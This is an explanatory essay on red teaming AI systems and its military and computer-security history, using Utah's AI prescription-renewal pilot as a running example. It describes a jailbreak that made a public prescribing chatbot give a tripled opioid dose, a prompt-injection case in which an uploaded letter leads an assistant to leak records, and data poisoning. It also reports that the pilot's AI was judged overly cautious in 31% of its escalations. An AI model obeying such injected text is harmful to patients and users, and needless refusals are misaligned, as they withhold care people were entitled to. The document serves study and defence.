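# Red teaming of AI models: where the method came from and how an exercise is structured

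## What red teaming is, and how it differs from other tests

Red teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system by taking an attacker's point of view. The people who do this, called the red team, work on behalf of the owner, who wants to fix the flaws before a real opponent finds them. Military staffs and computer-security teams used the method for decades before AI developers adopted it. In AI, the target is usually a language model or a product that contains one. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type.

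### A pharmacy assistant, tested in two ways

A pharmacy might put an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about their medicines and reorder prescriptions that a doctor has already written. An ordinary test checks how well the assistant does this job. Testers compare its answers to common customer questions with a pharmacist's. They reorder valid prescriptions and check that the right drug and dose arrive. They also try to reorder lapsed prescriptions to see whether the assistant refers the patient to a doctor.

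An attacker would skip most of this and try to get the assistant to reorder a drug for someone who is not the patient, raise a dose for a customer who claims to be a nurse, or tell a stranger what the neighbours are taking. The ordinary tester wants to know whether the system does what it should, while the attacker wants to know what someone can make it do. Ordinary testers take their cases from a job description, whereas attackers choose each input after seeing what the last one did, and they look for inputs that nobody thought to write down. An assistant that handles 999 reorders in 1,000 correctly has done well by ordinary standards, but that average is much less reassuring when an attacker who finds the remaining case can repeat it at will.

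There is a close real counterpart in Utah, which has let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions through a chatbot since January 2026. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), patients confirm their identity, the chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and the software looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies had pilots in the state's experiment by October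 2026.

Doctronic's system has gone through something like the ordinary test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it withheld a renewal and escalated the case, physicians thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. These results are preliminary, because the sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own doctors. The patients had also come for a refill and presumably told the truth, so the results probably don't show how the system handles deception.

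Mindgard, a London firm that sells security testing for AI, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot by giving it invented regulatory updates. The chatbot then gave a dose for a strong opioid painkiller that was triple the usual amount and repeated falsehoods about vaccines, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Doctronic did not dispute that the chatbot had produced unsafe text. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News, in *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), that the Utah system is built differently. He said it takes the list of medicines from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. He added that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". Mindgard's founder replied that the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

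The attack showed a weakness in the public chatbot, but it did not show whether the renewal system could resist attack. Doctronic's account of its protections does not settle this either, because the purpose of attacking a system is to test such accounts. The Utah Office of AI Policy concluded from its own review that the pilot's protections "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That finding is reasonable for typical users, but red teams imitate people who are trying to defeat the protections.

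### The basic vocabulary

Much of the dispute in Utah is about the **target**, the model or complete system under attack. A language model alone takes in a **prompt**, an input such as text or an image, and returns an output. The pharmacy's assistant combines a model with the pharmacy's standing instructions, a connection to patient records and a tool that places orders. It is an **AI agent** because it can act through tools as well as write replies. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, uses the same term for Doctronic's system. Like a model, an agent can mislead people with bad text, but it can also send out the wrong drug before anyone has read anything.

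**Safeguards** are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop an AI system from causing or helping with harm. Some are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and others surround it. MedCity News reported that Doctronic's outer safeguards include a fixed list of about 190 medicines and a second layer of AI that monitors conversations for signs of danger. Testers who attack only the model will not test the outer safeguards or find faults in the connections between the parts.

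Before attacking, a red team needs a **threat model**, which states who might attack, what they want, what access and skill they have, and what harm could follow. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about someone talking an employee into opening the door, personnel files are more useful, and lockpicks may even give the visitor away. A team with the wrong equipment can fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

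A threat model can include people who have no technical skill and wish nobody harm. One of CSET's examples concerns members of the public who act on false legal advice from a chatbot. Pavelle was arguing about a threat model when he played down the danger of people tricking the Utah system into improper doses of the drugs on its list: "I don't know that there's a large black market for statins." That is a fair point about dealers in stolen medicines, but it applies less to a patient who hides a new stomach ulcer to avoid a doctor's appointment. Alan Smith, the physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous in patients who develop internal bleeding.

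The red team's opponent is the **blue team**, the people who own or defend the target. At the pharmacy, these would be the staff who built the assistant and keep it running. In computer security, a neutral group called the white team may referee between them, as NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. The two sides agree on **rules of engagement**, which set what the attackers may do, which systems they may attack, and when they must stop. The pharmacy might insist on invented patients and a dummy warehouse so that no real medicine is shipped.

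Two kinds of attack come up often in red teaming. A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The person typing is normally the attacker, as the Mindgard researchers were. In a **prompt injection**, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read while it works for somebody else. For example, a customer might upload a referral letter without knowing that it contains a line telling the assistant to send the customer's records to an outside address, and may never notice. CSET gives a similar case in which an AI assistant with access to company email follows instructions hidden in a message and passes private data to outsiders. Prompt injection matters most for agents, because they read a lot of material that their users did not write and can act on it.

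A **judge**, which may be a person or another AI model, then decides whether the attack worked, based on a definition of success chosen beforehand. Mindgard succeeded if success means producing unsafe text, but not if it means getting a prescription to a pharmacy, which Mindgard did not show. CSET's survey of 23 testing resources found that more than half of the tools that could run tests directly included AI judges, and that their documentation did not discuss how reliable those judges were.

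The **attack success rate** is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. The rate can differ greatly depending on which of these is counted. Suppose a red team sets itself 20 goals against the pharmacy assistant and tries each one 10 times, and the judge counts 12 successes spread over 6 of the goals. The rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%, when counted by attempt, and 6 out of 20, or 30%, when counted by goal. The rate also depends on the attackers' skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time as developers improved their training methods, but such a trend describes only the attacks that testers tried.

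### Four neighbouring practices

A benchmark asks every system the same fixed questions so that the scores are comparable. The pharmacy could run 500 questions from a pharmacology exam through three rival assistants and buy the one with the highest score. The questions may also be attacks. Garak, a software tool that CSET treats as a typical benchmark, sends models a set of prompt-injection attempts. But a fixed list leaves no room to follow up on a promising reply, and it lacks new attack methods until someone updates it. Red teamers adapt as they go, which makes their results harder to compare.

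An audit checks conduct against a standard. An auditor at the pharmacy might pull a hundred reorders from the files and check that each has the doctor's approval the contract requires. The Utah Office of AI Policy did this on a small scale when it found Doctronic's first two monthly reports in substantial compliance with their agreement. A company can pass an audit even if its assistant is easy to jailbreak, as long as the standard has no rule about jailbreaks.

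Under a bug bounty, an organisation promises a reward to any outsider who reports a genuine flaw. For example, the pharmacy might pay a customer who shows that the assistant discloses other people's prescriptions. Anyone can take part and look wherever they like. A bounty also gives participants somewhere to report what they find. Mindgard told Axios that it wrote to Doctronic's support desk in January 2026, received an automated message that the matter was resolved, and wrote again to say that the flaws were still there, but the ticket was closed a second time.

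The test most similar to red teaming is the penetration test, a technical attempt to break into a system, often with the defenders' knowledge. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors who work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. At the pharmacy, they might spend an announced week trying to reach the prescription database through the login page. According to the federal security guidance reproduced in STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team*, red-team exercises extend the aims of penetration testing to the organisation's whole ability to defend itself, which would include the pharmacy's help desk and night staff. A test confined to security features could also miss problems with an AI assistant, which can recommend a dangerous dose even when every password is secure and all the code runs as its programmers intended.

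In a red-team exercise, the organizers choose a target, a threat model and rules, then recruit a team and give it access to the target. The team attacks, and the results are judged and reported to the target's owner. Repairs are then made and the target is tested again.

### A narrow and a broad sense

People who work on AI disagree about how much of this the term "red teaming" requires. The narrow sense comes from security, where NIST's *red team* entry defines the team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Mindgard would probably not qualify under that definition, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that Doctronic invited its researchers in. The Utah Office of AI Policy nevertheless called their work a "third-party red teaming report". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the term more broadly, to cover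 any systematic search by dedicated people for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". Its definition doesn't require an imagined enemy or the owner's permission.

The disagreement over what counts as red teaming is partly historical. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public red teaming of generative AI both to the security profession, whose red teaming has military origins, and to a looser tradition of technology companies enlisting ordinary users to look for problems. Specialists still disagree about the term. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, CSET's summary of a December 2024 workshop, reports that participants generally thought red teaming involves adversarial methods, but that some practitioners and researchers reject even that, because the term has come to include safety tests in which nobody plays an opponent. The summary also describes the line between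 red teaming and capability elicitation (testing what a system can do) as particularly unclear.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compared existing practices and found that they differed in purpose, in what was tested, in setting and in the decisions that followed. It concluded that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Two developers can both truthfully say they red-teamed a model, even if one hired specialists to attack the finished product for a month and the other had employees type provocative questions into an early version for an afternoon. A red-teaming result, including any in the history that follows, therefore means little unless the reader knows what the team attacked, under what threat model, and who judged the outcome.

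## Red teams in the military and in computer security, from the 1960s to the 2010s

### Where the name came from

Institutions appointed people to argue against them long before the term "red team" existed. *Friendly Fire* (2015), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, begins with the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Roman Catholic Church. The office is a forerunner of red teaming but not the source of its name. The review dates it to the 13th century, but a podcast from The CyberWire, a security news outlet, connects it with Lawrence Justinian, a bishop of Venice who died in 1456, so the date is uncertain.

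The term "red team" seems to come from the United States in the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Around the same time, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, set up a red team and a blue team to examine which company should get a contract for an experimental aircraft. Another early exercise modelled the negotiation of an arms-control treaty.

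All three stories rely on Zenko's book, a secondary work written some fifty years after the events. The RAND story is the most plausible because it fits a wider military habit. NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, noted in a review of the book that people with a military background remember maps with friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red, and that they call thinking like the enemy "turning the map around". The McNamara story, if accurate, shows that officials used the words, but it is less helpful for explaining what they meant, since neither team seems to have played an enemy.

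A rival account traces the colours to the Prussian army, which in the early 19th century trained officers with a tabletop game called Kriegsspiel. One group drew up the battle plan and another played the opposition. The CyberWire's host gives this account on the strength of an online article, which is thin support. Kriegsspiel is good evidence that the practice is old, but not that the English phrase began there. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still described the current use of the term as "relatively new".

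The Board's historical appendix describes a war game in May 1942, in which the Japanese fleet spent four days rehearsing its plans for Midway and beyond. The exercise had an opposing side, but Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they hurt the Japanese. At one point somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank. The answer was vague, and nobody in the room could make the commanders give a clear one. Nobody made a plan, and about a month later American carriers appeared on the force's flank. Many of the officers had doubted the plan for the operation but did not say so.

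### Team B

In May 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment in competitive analysis. Sixteen outside experts would study the same secret material on Soviet forces as government analysts and write a rival assessment. Critics had complained since 1974 that the official estimates understated Soviet strength. Bush's predecessor, William Colby, had turned down a similar request because he doubted that an ad hoc group could do better than the whole intelligence community. The experts formed three panels, on low-altitude air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

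The exercise had a reasonable justification. Pipes accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. If American analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared the American view that nuclear war was unwinnable, more work by the same analysts would not have corrected the mistake. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, agrees that outside scrutiny made sense in theory, since it can push analysts to be open about their assumptions and methods.

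The choice of members undid much of this. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, complained that the panel consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Unlike a devil's advocate, who argues a case whether or not he believes it, Pipes's panel believed its case before it saw the files, so the government had set one possible bias against another. Someone leaked the findings to the press soon after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election that November, and people cited them in the public debate about arms spending.

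Team B's weapons forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution reviewed the dispute after the government had declassified most of the records, and concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always enlarged the threat. The team's treatment of submarine detection shows how this could happen. The US Navy would not release its data to Team B or the CIA, and the team stressed that the probability of advanced Soviet research was greater than zero. Nobody could refute that claim, but it didn't help officials decide how worried to be.

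Pipes said in 2003 that later evidence had fully confirmed his view of Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert concedes that Team B made mistakes but argues that Russian sources support it on the main issues. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains more convincingly why the two camps never agreed. Soviet plans for fighting a war were clearly offensive, as Pipes maintained, and almost nobody denied it. But there were many signs that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a war at nearly any cost. On this reading, Pipes's panel was right about military doctrine but wrong to infer political intentions from it. Bush himself concluded that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

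Zenko would not call Team B a red team. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's summary of his book, a red team takes the adversary's point of view, while a "B team" develops a competing analysis from the policymaker's. The Defense Science Board counted both as red teams, and its broader use of the term has been more influential.

### The Defense Science Board's study of 2003

Shortly after the American invasion of Iraq, the Board's task force argued that the Pentagon needed red teams more than before, because the new adversaries were harder to spy on than the Soviet Union and because victory breeds complacency. The Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". The task force defined a red team as any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions, and it distinguished three types.

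Surrogate adversaries play the enemy. They include the opposing forces at military training centres, groups that try to break into a computer network, and engineers who invent counters to a new American weapon under conditions like the enemy's. Devil's advocates criticise a plan and may offer an alternative, without having to imitate anyone. The Board's example was a 1998 commission on ballistic missiles, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. General advisory boards, whose members have often held senior posts elsewhere, give independent judgment and feedback on ideas to whoever appointed them.

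The Board had some stake in this classification. Donald Rumsfeld, who chaired the 1998 commission, was by 2003 the Secretary of Defense whom the Board was advising. Jasper Welch, a retired general on the task force, had advised Team B. The study uses "team B" as a name for the method of offering alternative interpretations, but its historical appendix, which covers both successes and failures, omits the 1976 exercise.

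The task force also discussed why red teams fail. It thought the main difficulty was balancing independence against interaction. A team that works too closely with its sponsor may be captured by the bureaucracy, or may compromise its own independence by trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. A team too far from decision-makers becomes marginal. If it rarely talks to the blue team, it becomes just another outside critic, and the Board remarked that the Pentagon already had plenty of those for free. A team that leaks its findings loses the confidence of the officials who might have acted on them. Some teams do not take the job seriously, which is understandable, since task force members said they had rarely been given a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves.

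Surrogate adversaries may also be too weak to trouble the defenders, perhaps because they lack money or staff. Or they may mirror-image, playing an enemy who fights as Americans would. Pipes had accused the CIA's analysts of the same mistake, so an official cannot assume that appointing a red team will correct it.

The Board found examples in missile defence of red teams that did good work but had little effect. Some described the decoys and other aids that an enemy might build, but they hardly met the blue side and had little influence on the programme. Another project brought together about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees, gave them no secret information, and asked them to design countermeasures to American systems. They often built the devices as well, using commercial software and standard machine tools. Over more than a dozen missions, several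 of these devices worked well enough to go into real flight tests, but the Board could not tell whether the project had made much difference to missile defence.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, red teams from the Federal Aviation Administration found severe weaknesses at Boston's Logan airport, where two of the four hijacked flights began. Some former team members believe the agency deliberately ignored their results. Their account fits the Board's description of a marginal team, but nobody can know whether repairs would have stopped the hijackers. Finding flaws is often easier than getting them fixed. In 2015, undercover agents got weapons and fake explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

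The task force also discussed Millennium Challenge 2002, a simulation run the year before by Joint Forces Command, a US military headquarters. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) called it the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history to that point, and reported that a controversy began when the red team learned that a script guaranteed an American win. The officer who had commanded the opposing force took his concerns to the Board. The Board found that the organisers had billed the event as an experiment with some free play for the enemy but then made free play impossible, which made it "more demonstration than experiment". Admiral Ugaki had got the same result sixty years earlier by overruling his umpires.

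The Board considered culture the most important factor in a red team's success. Red teams do well where people value internal criticism, but the organisations that most need them often tolerate it least. A team also needs what the Board called top cover, meaning protection from someone senior enough to make others listen. It must be free to criticise but accountable for being timely, relevant and discreet, and managers need a set process for considering its findings while they can still act on them. Red and blue should meet often, with the aim of preparing blue better rather than having either side win. Members need imagination and a suitable temperament, which many talented people lack. Managers usually call in a red team after they have spent too much to change course, but attacking an idea harshly when it is very new can kill a promising one.

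The Board's best example was the US Navy's SSBN Security Program. SSBN is the Navy's abbreviation for submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter an attack only if an enemy cannot find them. The Navy started the programme in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. In the mid-1980s the programme shifted towards assessing what the intelligence agencies had found, and by 2003 it had turned to terrorism and to security in port. During the Cold War a submarine force was required to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange, but later planners required it to survive for days or months.

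The Board attributed the programme's longevity to principles that had hardly changed. The programme had a purpose that everyone accepted, steady funding and very capable staff. It had access to the details of the submarines, which Team B had lacked when it speculated about Soviet submarine detection. It was free to criticise, and it answered to a senior official who could order fixes but was not part of the submarine programme's management. It also worked closely with the intelligence agencies but was not under their control.

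This red team may have had an easier subject than most. As the Board acknowledged, the programme reasoned from physics and from what is practical at sea, and did not have to guess at a foreign government's culture or intentions. The principles sound sensible, but we cannot tell from one long-lived programme which of them helped it last. The study as a whole calls for similar caution, because it relied on what red teams told the task force and on the members' own experience, and did not compare organisations that used red teams with similar ones that did not.

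The Board asked the Secretary of Defense to have officials write a guide to good practice, to make red teaming a subject at military colleges, and to set up a few new teams in critical areas. The US Army created a permanent red-team office in 2004, and courses for red-team members followed. In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still explaining to commanders why they should have such teams, in a doctrine note described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. They gave much the same reasons as the Board, including groupthink and complacency.

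### Tiger teams and the flaw hypothesis methodology

Computer security developed its own version of red teaming in the 1970s. By then hundreds of people could use one large computer at once from separate terminals, and the owners needed to know whether one user could read another's files or take over the machine. They invited groups of specialists, often called tiger teams, to try. *Lecture 20* (2025), from a UC Davis course on computer security, still gives "tiger team attack" and "red team attack" as names for the same kind of study.

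The best-known procedure came from Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, a company that had begun as part of RAND. He published his flaw hypothesis methodology in 1973 and described it at length for the US Navy two decades later in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (Weissman, 1995). He defined a flaw as an undocumented capability that someone can exploit to violate the security policy. Because nobody writes a specification for a flaw, his method has testers write down guesses about such capabilities and then check them one by one.

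He criticized what he called "hack and patch", where testers break in, the vendor repairs that one hole, and everyone starts again. The vendor always loses, because an attacker needs only one flaw and the vendor has to fix them all. He also opposed tests that had teams hunt for a planted file. In the early 1980s a secretive agency gave one team a week to reach a dummy file on a system it considered well protected. Within an hour the team had found the flaws it expected and was altering the operating system. A small error in the team's code then sent a printer into an endless loop. This alerted the agency's observer, who watched the team repair its break-in from another terminal. The agency stopped the exercise at once. It had learned that its system was vulnerable, but the team had spent hours preparing the break-in that it could have spent looking for other flaws.

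Weissman wanted a written plan before testing began. The plan defines when the test will end, for instance after a certain number of flaws, a certain time or a serious enough violation of policy, though he admitted that most tests end when the money runs out. It also specifies the exact system to be tested, which the vendor must not alter in the meantime. The testers should have a separate copy because they may crash it. The plan includes a threat model, chiefly whether the assumed attacker is an insider who can run programs on the machine or an outsider who can only send it inputs. Finally, it sets the resources, and Weissman thought four people for six months was about right, because the work is intense and testers become less productive after that.

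The testers then go through four stages, which he called flaw generation, confirmation, generalisation and elimination. In the late 1970s, a graduate class at the University of Michigan attacked the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system that several universities used. The students left an unusually clear record of how the method works in practice, *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues. The computing centre had invited the class to attack its main computer, which had about 25,000 authorised accounts and served more than 250 people at once on a typical afternoon.

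The rules limited the students to attacking the software, so they could not break into rooms, deceive staff or exploit office procedures. They played a knowledgeable person with an ordinary account who wanted to read or change other people's files or, failing that, to crash the machine. The designers claimed the system would be secure even against somebody who had read all its code, so the centre gave the students the code and the internal documents, and its staff lectured on how the parts worked. One of the twelve students managed the project, and the others divided into three groups. They knew operating systems well, but none had formal experience of breaking into one.

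#### Generating flaws

Testers first study the system, then meet to think of ways to attack it, writing each idea on its own sheet. Weissman listed ten productive sources of ideas and counted past flaws in similar systems among the best. Another is an unclear design, because if the designers cannot explain how the protection works, it probably has holes. Testers can pick a control that everything relies on, such as the password checker, and work out what it depends on. They can examine where unlike parts meet, such as hardware and operators, since often nobody was assigned to design that connection. They can also compare the system with its own security policy, or ask what happens if an assumption about its starting state is false.

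Testers can also look into oddities. If the manual limits names to eight characters, for example, a tester might try nine. The way a system is run day to day can suggest flaws. Some vendors had shipped systems that still had the accounts and passwords used to train new administrators. The tools that programmers used to build the system may have left debugging code behind. Weissman was least hopeful about finding plain coding mistakes, because there is no logic to where they occur.

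The students' most fruitful idea at Michigan was to try to trick a trusted system routine into changing the system's own records about a user's job. The system divided each job's memory into numbered segments. Segments 0 to 4 held the operating system, and the hardware prevented users from changing them. Segment 5 held the records, including the user's identity, account balance and privileges, and the user's programs and data started at segment 6. Hardware protection was impractical for segment 5 because the system itself had to write there, so software hid the segment whenever a user's own program was running. However, the program could still call trusted system routines, which could see segment 5.

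#### Confirming them

Testers rank the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to check. They check most flaws by reading code and documents, and run tests on the machine only when that is quicker or the flaw is complicated. Weissman expected one person to check 10 to 20 sheets a month.

The Michigan students used a small program to confirm the flaw they had found. When a user's program called a system routine, it supplied a list of addresses where the routine should store its answers. The routine checked that every address lay in the user's memory before starting work. But the list was also in the user's memory, so the routine could store its first answer on top of the list and change an address it had already checked. The routine then stored its next answer at the new address, in segment 5, without checking it again.

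#### Generalising from them

A confirmed flaw may be one example of a wider weakness, in which case repairing it alone achieves little. Testers look for similar flaws, and these become new ideas for the first stage. Several routines in the Michigan system had the same fault. Weissman described a class of such flaws, in which something changes between when a system checks it and when the system uses it. He also noted that testers can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. UC Davis gives the example of one flaw that lets an outsider into an ordinary account and another that gives any account holder full privileges.

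The students took some time to see how serious their discovery was. Anyone who could write in segment 5 could take on another user's identity or raise their own privileges. Changing a single bit there would switch off the software protection, and a program could then make a call that switched off the hardware protection for segments 0 to 4. Once the students understood that all the other defences depended on segment 5, they stopped tracing what an attacker could do after getting in and looked for more ways to get in. They also stopped studying the code for input and output devices, a rich source of flaws in other systems, because in this one an attacker could reach it only after defeating the system's protection. They considered mapping these dependencies the most important part of the study, and far more useful than trying to read all of the code.

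#### Eliminating them

In Weissman's last stage, the testers recommend repairs. If a flaw is too expensive to fix, they suggest outside protection, such as tighter control over who may use the machine. Repairs can create new flaws, so he wanted the whole test repeated afterwards. UC Davis treats this stage as optional and usually leaves it to the designers, who understand the system better than the testers. At Michigan, the known flaws were gone by the time the study was published, but one had leaked during the project, which made the students more careful. The Defense Science Board later listed leaks among the causes of red team failure. In computing, leaks also help real attackers.

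The students found several ways to take complete control of the machine. They also found ways to get free computer time, passwords in memory that every user could read, and a rare sequence of instructions that froze the system. The file system withstood every direct attack. Hebbard and colleagues wrote that the team found flaws at an increasing rate until time ran out at the end of the semester, so the number found gives little indication of how many remained. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the system gave its users "excellent security", which they based partly on the fact that such an intensive effort had turned up only a few critical flaws.

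### From software to whole organisations

The Michigan rules had excluded deception, but later studies made it their main subject. UC Davis teaches a case in which testers set out to learn whether outsiders could get into a company's computers. They collected employees' names from the internet, then posed as staff in a few telephone calls and had the company's internal directory sent to them. In another call, they obtained a list of people hired that week. They rang the new employees, claimed to be from the computer centre and gave them a "Computer Security Awareness Briefing", during which the employees handed over their logins and passwords. The testers had correctly hypothesised that the company did not fully explain its password rules to newcomers, a weakness that examining the software would not have revealed.

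In June 1997, the US government ran a similar exercise on a national scale, called Eligible Receiver 97. A red team from the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team had no inside information and used hacking tools that anyone could download, but it gained full control of computers on more than 36 government networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing on the results, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, describes it as the first large-scale exercise to test the response to an attack on the military's information systems, and reports "significant vulnerabilities".

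Accounts of the exercise's effects differ. The National Security Archive, a private research group that published declassified records of the exercise, says it led directly to what became US Cyber Command. The word "directly" seems strong, since the command opened more than a decade later. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* credits the exercise with prompting the Defense Department to appoint a chief information officer, and quotes the Stanford researcher Herb Lin, who thought it was useful because it "got a lot of people's attention". Much of the record is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws the department fixed.

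### What a failed attack proves

In all these cases the red team got in. If testers can show and repeat the steps of a successful attack, the flaw exists. A failure to get in is harder to interpret. UC Davis teaches that penetration testing can prove the presence of vulnerabilities but not their absence. Testers try a limited number of attacks, and they may not think of the one that would work or have time to try it.

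Weissman's figures suggest how much a test leaves out. On a system with weak protection, he expected four people working for six months to list about 1,000 possible flaws, check the 400 most important and confirm 50 to 100 of them. About 600 less promising ones would go unchecked, in addition to any the team never thought of, and minor flaws can combine into major ones. According to UC Davis, the method also depends on how good the testers are and offers no systematic way to cover a whole system.

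The US government's standard for secure computers required a product to undergo penetration testing that found no flaws before it could earn one of the higher ratings. Weissman, who was writing about this standard, said that penetration testing "can not prove or even demonstrate that a system is flawless", but that it can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. Hebbard and colleagues similarly thought that security means making a break-in cost more than it is worth, and that a penetration study gives a rough test of that cost.

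On this view, how much a buyer can learn from a failed attack depends on who the attackers were and what they had to work with, and quantifying it is a hard statistical problem. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It can establish that certain flaws are absent, but UC Davis warns that such a proof normally covers a particular program, design or environment. It does not rule out a badly configured machine or a new employee giving out a password over the telephone.

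## From machine-learning security to the 2020 report on verifying AI claims

### Attacks on software that learns from examples

The testers of the 1970s could usually trace a flaw to a piece of code or a bad assumption in the design. This became harder in the 2010s, when companies began to rely on machine learning. Programmers give a machine-learning program a large number of examples, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit them. A classifier, for instance, can learn to separate spam from ordinary email this way. Because no one writes out the rule it uses, testers cannot read the rule to look for mistakes.

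Researchers found that they could fool image classifiers with changes that would not mislead a person. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a green light because someone has stuck a few pieces of tape on the sign. Specialists call such an altered input an adversarial example. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's engineers, explains that the alteration can look like random noise even though the attacker has designed it to exploit something specific about the target.

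Other attacks begin before the system is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a program learns from. For instance, someone might repeatedly report a rival's antivirus software as malware until a security product learns to block it. Attackers can also extract information from a finished model by sending it questions, as any customer could. With enough answers, they can build a working copy of the model or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

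Defences against these attacks were poor. In a 2019 talk, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave that subject its mathematical theory, because other researchers broke new defences so easily. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, thought the comparison also fitted companies using machine learning. They worked at Microsoft and had interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most in fields such as security, health care and government. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of these attacks. Of the 25 that answered the question properly, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

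The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt most. Ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as the tape on the stop sign. The researchers suggested that many remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users corrupted what it learned. They also noted that none of the organisations seemed to make cars or drones. The sample was small and left out start-ups, so the exact figures matter little, but it was clear that few of these organisations worried most about the attacks best known from research.

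### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed red teaming as part of the answer. The report considered how criminals, governments and others might use AI to harm people, or might attack AI systems that people rely on. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security companies and the AI developer OpenAI. They wanted AI developers to learn from computer security, and the first practice they listed was "extensive use of red teaming", especially for critical systems. They described the method much as a security specialist would, as planned attacks on an organisation's systems and practices that stop short of lasting damage.

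Brundage and colleagues thought two subjects were particularly well suited to red-team exercises. One was hacking with the help of AI. Many of the dangers they described were hypothetical, and an exercise could show how much skill an attack took and how well the defences worked. They had in mind something like the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA in which computer programs competed at hacking, but with a wider range of attacks, including attempts to deceive staff.

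The other subject was adversarial machine learning. The field had plenty of theory, but systematic testing of AI systems in actual use had "only just begun". The report mentions two early efforts. One was CleverHans, a free software library for testing models against known attacks, and the other was a 2017 contest between attackers and defenders at a leading machine-learning conference. Neither involved a team attacking a company's product on the company's behalf.

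The report also listed questions it did not try to answer. Can red teams find most of the serious vulnerabilities, or are there too many ways to attack? Who should run the exercises, and what incentive would they have? Do the people who build AI systems have the skills to undermine them? How can red teams share what they learn with other organisations at risk without also teaching criminals?

### Threat modelling and the first company red teams

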